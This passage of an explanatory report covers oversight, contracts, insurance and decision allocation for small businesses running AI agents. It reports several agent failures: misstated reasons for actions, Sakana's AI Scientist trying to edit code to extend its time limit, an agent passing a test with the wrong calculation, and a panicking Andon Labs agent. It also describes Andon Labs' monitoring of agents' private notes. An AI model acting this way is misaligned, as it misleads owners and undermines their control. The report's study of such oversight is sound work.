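Suppose instead that 999 of the decisions are fine and one is a $9,000 payment to a fraudster. The same sample has only a 5% chance of including that payment, and by the time she reads it the money has probably gone. Finding it also helps her less, since there may be no further cases to prevent. Random sampling therefore works well for finding recurring mistakes but protects poorly against a single disaster, which has to be prevented in advance, for example by a payment limit at the bank.

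Even if all 50 sampled decisions are right, the true error rate could be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The formula also gives only the chance that the sample contains an error, and the experiments suggest that she may read the error without noticing it. If she recognizes half the errors she sees, her chance of finding a frequent one in a sample of 50 falls from 92% to 72%.

She can use planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, to estimate how many errors she misses. An employee could put ten wrong answers into a copy of the month's decisions, so that no customer receives them, and count how many she finds. Ten is too few for a precise figure, but if she finds only three, improving how she checks is more important than enlarging the sample.

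A reviewer can see some patterns only by counting. Each of 50 cancelled shifts may have a sensible explanation, but if six employees work similar hours, each should lose about eight. If one employee lost 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the reviewer should find out why. She might never have noticed the imbalance by reading the 50 explanations one by one.

### What a log leaves out

An owner who reviews a sample of the agent's log can find only the errors the log shows. If it records only the agent's actions, the owner won't find a complaint the agent ignored or a warning it should have given. Any reasons the agent gave may also be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that around 10% of the time his agent gave the wrong reason for what it had done, and sounded very confident anyway.

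Keeping records of work can also change the work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on Philip Agre's 1993 theory about computers that track people's work. Before a computer can track an activity, someone has to divide it into units that the computer can record. The organization then rearranges the work to produce those units, and people start to behave with the record in mind. The paper calls this process "accountability capture" when an organization does it to account for its algorithms.

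One example is an employer that uses software to check how often staff come to the office. The employer documents what the software counts, so employees may learn that tapping an entry card counts as a day's attendance. Some then practise "coffee badging", which means tapping in, staying briefly and going home. The employer may respond by also recording when people leave. Each round produces more data, but not necessarily more work in the office.

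The researchers also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of them thought the change was for the better. Some employees had become more careful, for example when entering customers' details. But 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and 16 said their organization had found problems in its records, such as missing details. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data before an audit to meet their targets and changed it back afterwards.

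The respondents were recruited online and had software experience, and the survey wasn't specifically about AI agents, so the percentages may not apply to shops, but the mechanism could easily operate in one. If the log includes every written message between the agent and the staff, an employee with a delicate request may call the owner instead, and the log will make the team look more contented than it is. If the owner requires a reason for every refused refund, the agent will give one each time, whether or not it is the real reason for the refusal.

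The owner's behaviour may change too. The Amsterdam ruling against Uber, whose reviewers couldn't show what they had contributed, gives her good reason to record her reviews. If the record is a box marked "reviewed", on a busy day she will be tempted to tick it without reading. Writing a sentence about what she checked takes longer, but it is harder to do without having looked.

Comparing the log with records that neither the agent nor the staff can edit also helps. Once a month, a reviewer could check the refunds in the log against the bank statement. A refund on the statement that is missing from the log deserves more of the reviewer's time than another 50 entries that look fine.

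## What vendor contracts and insurance leave with the owner

Even a careful owner will miss some of her agent's errors, and she will usually be legally responsible for them. The vendor's standard terms and her insurance policies determine whether she also bears the cost.

Suppose the garden centre with twelve employees is in the United States and pays $100 a month for its agent. A customer asks the agent whether she can plant yew beside a paddock, and it tells her yew is safe. Yew is highly poisonous to horses, and two of hers die. She claims $50,000 from the garden centre.

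### What the vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's output suits the purpose and where a person should review it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their agents do, buy and share, and require them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". The assistants in Intuit's QuickBooks, an accounting program for small firms, can carry out operations for the user. Intuit's *U.S. Terms of Service* (2026) make the user "solely responsible" for any resulting actions or omissions.

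These clauses make the owner responsible for checking, which people often do badly. They also give the vendor a defence. If the owner complains about the yew answer, the vendor can reply that she should have reviewed it before it went out, even though she bought the agent to avoid answering every enquiry herself.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's business contracts are similar on most points that matter here. The OpenAI column comes from the company's May 2025 services agreement. The version dated January 2026 kept the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to such contracts.

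| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None that output is accurate | The service will broadly match its documentation, but no warranty that output is accurate |
| Claims by outsiders that the vendor will pay | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Most the vendor will pay for other losses | Fees from the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

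The vendors' indemnities, which are promises to pay someone else's legal claims, cover claims that a shop is unlikely to face. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of AI-related lawsuits. The patent claims challenged how AI systems are built, which is a matter for developers. A garden centre is more likely to face a claim from a customer or a rejected applicant, which neither indemnity covers. OpenAI also extends its indemnity for output to ChatGPT Enterprise customers but does not mention ChatGPT Business, the plan a small firm would more likely buy.

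An owner who runs her shop from a personal subscription has a different contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern Claude Pro, for example, so the business indemnity may not cover her.

### A $50,000 claim and a $1,200 cap

The garden centre has paid $1,200 in fees over the past 12 months. If it has to pay the customer $50,000 and recovers the maximum from the vendor, it still loses $48,800. If it had been subscribed for only two months, the cap would be $200. To raise the cap to $50,000, the owner would have to spend about $4,170 a month on the agent.

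She may not get even the $1,200. The vendor never promised the answers would be accurate, so she needs another legal ground for her claim. The vendor could also argue that money she paid to a customer is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether. Under Anthropic's terms, an American customer must try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days and then go to arbitration in San Francisco, which would probably cost her more than she could win.

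Vendors have a reasonable case for capping their liability. A company that charges $100 a month doesn't know whether the owner will use the agent to answer questions about opening hours or about poisonous plants. But the cap is based on the subscription price, which has little to do with the harm an agent can cause.

The cap binds only the owner and the vendor. The customer with the dead horses never agreed to it, so she could try to sue the vendor directly, as Derek Mobley sued Workday. But in the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers promise to cover its costs if an outsider brings a claim related to their "Customer Content", which includes the agent's output as well as what they typed. The cap does not apply to this promise. The garden centre could therefore have to reimburse the vendor for the customer's claim and the vendor's legal fees.

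### Records and interruptions

To contest the claim, the owner needs to know exactly what the agent told the customer. OpenAI states that administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may have access to logs of how their staff use it. For ChatGPT Business, OpenAI mentions only adding, removing and suspending users. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* are more favorable to small customers, since they describe both the Team and Enterprise plans as giving the customer access to the data its users submit. That data may not include what the agent did in other programs.

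OpenAI also agrees to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends. That protects privacy, but California employers must keep records of automated employment decisions for four years, so they should export those records before changing vendors.

The owner can also bear losses when the agent stops working. According to Shumaker, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for losses from such a suspension. Shumaker suggests negotiating over notice, data export and replacement models, but a garden centre has no bargaining power. It can keep a current copy of the roster and supplier list that staff can open without the agent.

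### Which policy would pay

American small firms typically buy general liability insurance, often in a package with property cover. It pays for injury to outsiders, damage to their property, and certain other wrongs such as libel, and it normally pays for lawyers too. Claims by employees and job applicants need a separate employment practices policy. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks, and errors and omissions insurance covers professional mistakes that cost a client money. A small shop may have only general liability insurance.

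| What the agent did | Policy most likely to respond | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Told a customer that yew was safe for horses | General liability | An exclusion for generative AI |
| Marked down older applicants | Employment practices | The firm never bought this policy |
| Emailed the customer list to a stranger | Cyber | The insurer questions how much access the agent had |
| Gave a client wrong tax advice | Errors and omissions | An exclusion for any use of AI |
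| Ordered 1,000 unwanted shrubs | Usually none | An ordinary business loss |

Most of these policies predate AI agents and don't mention them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither explicitly covers AI losses nor excludes them. The law firm Fenwick notes that cyber and technology policies could cover AI failures on this basis, but leaves the extent of cover unclear. A deletion like the one at PocketOS might not be covered, since some cyber policies require an attack and nobody attacked the company.

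### The exclusions of January 2026

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In July 2025 it published forms, effective January 2026, that insurers can choose to attach to general liability policies to exclude generative AI.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI | The dead horses |
|---|---|---|
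| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and wrongs such as libel | Probably excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Wrongs such as libel only | Still covered |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | Probably excluded from that cover |

Without an exclusion, the garden centre's insurer might pay $49,000 of the claim, after a $1,000 deductible, plus the legal costs, but it might pay nothing if the policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion.

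The definition of generative AI is broad. It covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That includes any agent built on a language model, but not an old rostering program that follows fixed rules.

The exclusion in CG 40 48 (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025) applies to claims "arising out of" AI, even if AI wasn't the main cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim if the estimate contributed to it.

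An agent that manages a whole business makes the problem worse. The yew answer came straight from the agent, so the connection to AI is plain. But if a customer trips over a hose on a Saturday when the agent had rostered too few people to tidy up, the insurer could argue that this injury arose out of AI as well. A court might well find the connection too remote, but Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet shows how courts will read these clauses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) was still predicting disputes over them in December.

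Errors and omissions policies may have wider exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion that also applies to directors and officers insurance, which protects the board members of a company or association. It excludes claims over the use of AI, the organization's AI procedures, and any breach of a legal duty concerning AI. If members accuse a board of supervising its agent badly, the board could therefore have no cover.

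### How many policies have them

Insurers have moved fast to get permission to exclude generative AI from their policies. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and 97% of the total concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly hold. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed for exclusions by April.

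The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than these figures support. The records are filings with state regulators, and an insurer that files one form in 49 states creates at least 49 records, so around 50 insurers could account for all 2,369. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects rapid adoption but also thinks some insurers will hold back to keep customers, or cover AI for a higher premium.

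Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (2026) reports that most policyholders haven't checked their policies for AI exclusions. An owner can ask her broker in writing for the form number of every AI exclusion in her policies, and whether the insurer would accept CG 40 48 in place of CG 40 47. She should ask again at every renewal. Even a policy without an AI exclusion doesn't guarantee coverage, since Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) describes a risk of disputes when the wording doesn't mention AI.

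### Insurance written for AI

When insurers began excluding cyber risks from general liability policies, a business could already buy a separate cyber policy. Rosanes found no comparable AI policy from "admitted" insurers, whose policies state regulators have approved. Other insurers do sell AI policies, but if one of them fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its customers.

The early products come with conditions that suit a vendor with thousands of customers better than one shop. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. It assesses an AI system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected, so a single mistake isn't enough. If the garden centre's agent answered 95% of questions correctly when tested and still does, the yew answer may be one of the expected errors. The Artificial Intelligence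 Underwriting Company, an American startup, links its cover to an audit of the agent against a standard that it helped create.

### Insurers as inspectors

Some researchers expect insurance to control AI better than regulators can. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for insurers to use, calls insurance the most powerful lever available. An insurer loses money when an agent fails, so it has a reason to demand spending limits, logs and human approval. It can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them, and it doesn't need a new statute each time the technology changes. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) notes that car insurers pushed for airbags, and suggests higher premiums for agents with more freedom to act. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law gives the argument some appeal.

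Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay, an effect known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore examines when insurance reduces harm compared with leaving firms to face liability alone. It cites a paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw lessons from cybersecurity about the limits of regulation by insurance.

Insurers also lack the data to price the risk. If one small firm in 1,000 has a $50,000 claim each year, coverage costs $50 per firm before expenses. If the rate is one in 50, it costs $1,000, nearly as much as the garden centre pays for the agent. Insurers can't yet tell from past claims which rate is closer, and those claims may be a poor guide when the models change every few months. One faulty update could also cause the same error at thousands of shops on the same day, whereas fires at different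 shops are mostly unrelated.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of what agents do, rather than waiting years for claims. Insurers currently seem to overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed it adequately, while in another survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a system can be adequate without being mature. The paper describes explicit cover for agents as achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates.

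Even with better data, an insurer that collects a $1,000 premium from a garden centre can't spend $2,000 inspecting it, so it will probably send a questionnaire. The owner ticks "a person reviews the agent's messages", and nobody checks the answer until she makes a claim. If it is wrong, she can lose her cover. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its login security, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

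Insurers could inspect the vendor instead. Inspecting a product that 10,000 shops use would cost each shop very little, and the insurer could require the vendor to turn on payment limits and logs by default. Small firms would benefit more from this than from any questionnaire. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the harm that leads to claims. A customer whose two horses died will make a claim, but Tom, who lost a few Saturday shifts because of a note he has never seen, probably won't.

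## Which decisions an owner should keep

Tom's lost Saturdays will probably never lead to an insurance claim or a lawsuit, so it is up to the owner whether an agent should make such decisions at all. People who run or study agents give her conflicting advice.

### Four answers

Willison, who criticized the Stockholm café, wants people in the loop "for outbound actions that affect other people". Under his rule, the agent could count stock or draft a menu on its own, but a person would have to approve an order or an email to the police. Whether the rule covers a staff roster is less clear, since his objection mainly concerned outsiders.

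Andon Labs takes nearly the opposite view. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, states that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". The company wants to build organizations that run without people supervising each step. It relies on AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a system that might misbehave.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the monitoring at its vending machines. Other AI agents checked the shopkeeping agents' messages as they worked and reported anything clearly harmful. To save money, the company showed these monitors only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. The company therefore also had a reasoning model search the longer history from time to time. It also gave the shopkeeping agents a supposedly private place for notes, and monitored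 those too.

The report also shows that the company still relied on its staff, who could monitor almost every customer conversation and handled refunds by hand. "Mirage" is therefore better understood as a forecast about larger operations, where nobody could read everything the agents write. The case for limits is stronger. Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, thinks the trouble in Stockholm arose because someone told the AI to run a café without giving it proper limits, not because the AI was stupid.

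Another view is that people should make the decisions that affect other people's livelihoods, however accurate the machine is. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to making this law, because it allows only a human to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want independent human review for ordinary employees, which could still leave the first decision to software. Felix Carson's objection to working under Luna goes further than both the directive and their proposal.

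*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that human checks are not enough on their own. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used the speed of a single fly instead. That speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. Such examinations can take a long time. In another study the paper cites, five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

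Passi and Singh say that a reviewer needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and step in before the damage spreads. Developers often provide only a pause button or an approval prompt. The reviewer may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them to share the work of oversight. This is harder in a café, where the owner is both the organization and the reviewer, so only the vendor can take some of the work off her.

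### Why an agent is not managed like an employee

Owners have long delegated work to people they can't watch all day. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines how far the usual remedies for this problem apply to AI agents. He draws on the economics of delegation and on agency law, which governs people who act for others. He uses the law as an analogy and does not claim that AI agents are legal agents.

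Hidden information is a problem whether an owner delegates to a human manager or an AI agent. She can't be sure before she hires a manager that he will be good at the job, and afterwards she sees only part of what he does. The law requires a human agent to tell her facts that she would want to know. That duty is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers can't reliably establish what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

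Discretion is a problem because no instruction covers everything. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, but not which goods to sell or how. A human agent must interpret such an instruction as the owner would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask her. Kolt quotes computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system often takes to an extreme whatever its goal leaves out. For example, an agent told only to reduce a café's waste might order so little bread that the café runs out of sandwiches by noon.

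A manager also has a legal duty of loyalty, so he may not use his position to benefit himself or a competitor. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. A more ordinary concern is that for-profit companies build the agents. An agent might favour its vendor's own payment service, and the owner might never suspect a conflict of interest.

Employers usually deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and penalties, but a bonus doesn't motivate software. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that programming an AI to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also address motivation, while an AI agent's problem is often competence. A bonus would not have helped Mona, which didn't know that the Stockholm café had no stove.

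Monitoring is difficult when an agent works faster than anyone can read, and it reveals problems without preventing them. The owner also can't punish an agent with fines or shame. She can switch it off, but Kolt notes that this may be disruptive if important work depends on it.

Software has some advantages over a human manager, though. Kolt points out that it can record its activities automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on people. A café owner could test her agent for bias in a way she couldn't test a human manager, by changing one name and checking whether the roster changes, as researchers do with job applications.

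The owner can also limit an agent's powers more precisely than a manager's. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people entrusted with power can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. The owner has to trust a manager not to misuse the keys and the company card, but she can give an agent a card with a $150 limit and a login that can't change anyone's pay. Because incentives and penalties have so little effect on an agent, she should rely more on such limits than she would with an employee.

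### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between Willison and Andon Labs is about whether approval is worth its cost. Suppose a proportion *p* of the agent's actions are wrong, the reviewer catches a proportion *d* of the errors, and each uncaught error causes an irreversible loss *L*. If reviewing an action costs *c*, approval is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*.

Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are wrong, the owner catches half of the mistakes when she checks orders before approving them, and her time is worth $30 an hour. If a mistaken milk order wastes $40, checking each one saves 40 cents on average but takes a minute, which costs 50 cents. If a mistaken refrigerator order would lose her $2,000, checking saves $20 on average, and even five minutes of it costs only $2.50.

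*L* is smaller when an action can be reversed. If the seller takes the refrigerator back for a $50 fee, the saving falls to 50 cents, and reviewing the purchase afterward would be enough. Willison worries that an owner who counts only her own losses will leave out the time of the supplier or the police officer. Kolt similarly argues that agents should not serve only their users. If the owner includes these losses, more actions will need her approval in advance.

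Passi and Singh's argument is mainly about *d*, which may be close to zero when the reviewer has no time or sees only what the agent chose to show. Approval then achieves almost nothing, however large the possible loss. The experiments on human review give good reason to take this possibility seriously.

One can still argue for keeping livelihood decisions with people when the agent's error rate approaches zero and the formula favours letting it dismiss employees. An employee can ask a person for mercy, and a person can make an exception and has to live with the decision. But an owner may be prejudiced or in a bad mood, and some employees might prefer a consistent machine. Most applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment chose the AI interviewer, but that doesn't show that people would accept dismissal by software.

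A small employer doesn't have to settle this philosophical question. She may dismiss one person a year, so deciding herself takes little time, while a mistake could leave someone without an income. The question would matter much more at a company that makes thousands of such decisions.

An owner who keeps a decision must do more than approve the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the decisions she keeps, the owner should therefore take only facts from the agent, such as clock-in times, and no recommendations.

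### A café with eight staff

Suppose a café has eight employees and an agent that handles its orders, roster and messages. The owner can sort the café's decisions by whom a mistake would harm, whether she could undo it, and how often the decision comes up. The frequencies and minutes below are guesses, which she should replace after timing herself for two weeks.

| Decision | Whom a mistake harms | Can she undo it? | Times a week | Who decides | Her minutes a week |
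|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine customer question | Customer | Usually | 60 | Agent within limits, later review | 10 |
| Reorder bread, milk or coffee | Owner | Partly, since food spoils | 12 | Agent within limits, later review | 10 |
| Refund up to $20 | Owner | Rarely, but the sum is small | 5 | Agent within limits, later review | 5 |
| Answer a question about allergens | Customer, perhaps fatally | No | 5 | Approval | 10 |
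| Place a large order or use a new supplier | Owner and supplier | Seldom after delivery | 2 | Approval | 10 |
| Publish the roster | Staff | Until people make plans | 1 | Approval | 25 |
| Grant or refuse leave | Staff | Until people make plans | 2 | Approval | 5 |
| Write to an authority or a new contact | Outsiders | No | 3 | Approval | 15 |
| Give a warning, cut pay or judge a complaint | Employee | Only in part | One a month | Owner alone | 15 |
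| Hire or dismiss | Applicant or employee | Hardly ever | Five a year | Owner alone | 35 |

This comes to 2 hours 20 minutes a week: 65 minutes for approvals, 25 for later review and 50 for the decisions she makes alone. The last figure is an average, because most weeks she would hire nobody, but when a vacancy came up it might take six hours.

How often a decision comes up matters less than how much harm a mistake could do. Allergen questions come up as often as small refunds, but a wrong answer could kill someone. Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, asked who would be to blame if a customer of the Stockholm café got food poisoning (quoted in InternetUA). The business would very probably be legally liable, but that wouldn't help the customer. When someone asks about allergens, the agent can reply that a member of staff will answer,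 and the owner or a trained shift leader can then check the ingredients.

If the owner followed Willison's rule strictly, she would also have to approve the 77 routine answers, orders and refunds. At a minute each, that would take 77 minutes a week instead of the 25 she spends on later review, an increase of less than an hour. Approval fatigue is a bigger drawback, since she would get 90 requests a week instead of 13. A customer who asked at 11 p.m. whether the café opens on Sunday would also have to wait until morning for an answer.

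The difference grows with the business. If customers asked 600 questions a week, approving every answer would take nine more hours, while reading a sample of ten would still take ten minutes. Andon Labs is right that approving everything doesn't scale, but the owner of a café with eight staff has time to approve the most important decisions.

The owner has to enforce the limits through permissions rather than instructions, and the agent must not be able to change those permissions. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

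Approvals and spending limits don't reveal what the agent failed to do. According to Landymore, Mona sometimes ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A standing order with the bakery would prevent this, because the bread would arrive unless someone changed the order. The agent could adjust the quantity by up to a fifth either way.

The owner also needs a quick way to notice that something is wrong. A researcher in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied looked at a simple graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs should alternate, and if they didn't, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong. The owner could spend 20 minutes a week on a similar check of hours worked per person, food thrown away and opening times. She should take these figures from the time clock, the bin and the till, not from the agent.

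### An appeal route for staff

With another ten minutes a week on average for staff objections, the total comes to 2 hours 50 minutes. Passi and Singh advise organizations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords and contest its results. In a café, one page on the staff noticeboard could cover it:

1. The page lists what the agent decides and what only the owner decides.
2. An employee who objects speaks to the owner or writes to an address that the agent can't read.
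3. Where possible, the decision waits. He keeps his old shift, or at least his pay for it, until she answers.
4. She checks the original records, not the agent's summary, and replies in writing. Three days is reasonable for a roster, and less if the shift is sooner.
5. If he is appealing against her own decision, someone else hears him.

The last step is hard for a small business because the owner would usually be judging her own decision. Two café owners could agree to hear appeals from each other's employees, provided the employee consents to sharing the details. In an association, a board member who took no part in the decision could hear the appeal. An outsider may know little about the café, and a friend of the owner may be reluctant to contradict her. An outside review is still better than going back to the person who made the decision, particularly if she agrees in advance to give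 written reasons for rejecting the outsider's advice.

Complaints should stay out of the agent's notes. Otherwise the agent might record that an employee often objects to his shifts, then give him worse ones in the next roster because he appealed.

If nobody appeals for six months, the owner can ask each of the eight employees privately whether the agent has made a decision that seemed unfair.

### When the agent or the owner is away

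The agent may stop working because of an outage, an unpaid bill or a vendor's decision, or because the owner has switched it off after a mistake. The staff then need to be able to run the café without it. A folder behind the counter could hold:

- the roster for the next two weeks
- suppliers' telephone numbers and the usual quantities
- the ingredients and allergens of everything on the menu
- instructions for taking payments and for disconnecting the agent

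The owner should name a deputy who can use the folder and stop the agent without asking her. Once every three months, they could run the café for a day without the agent, so that they discover a problem like a missing password then rather than on a busy Saturday. When they restart the agent, someone has to enter the orders and shift changes it missed, or it may order everything again.

An agent that needs the owner's approval may not wait quietly when she is away. At one of its businesses, Andon Labs had its staff pay refunds by hand. When the staff did not respond for about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many nearly meaningless notes and tasks. If Mona had reacted the same way, it might have sent those notes and tasks to suppliers.

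An owner's silence should never count as approval. If the owner doesn't answer a request, the software can hold it, send one reminder and then pass it to the owner's deputy. The deputy can approve orders and answer allergen questions, but warnings and dismissals should wait until the owner is back. If an employee does something dangerous in the meantime, the deputy can send that person home on full pay.
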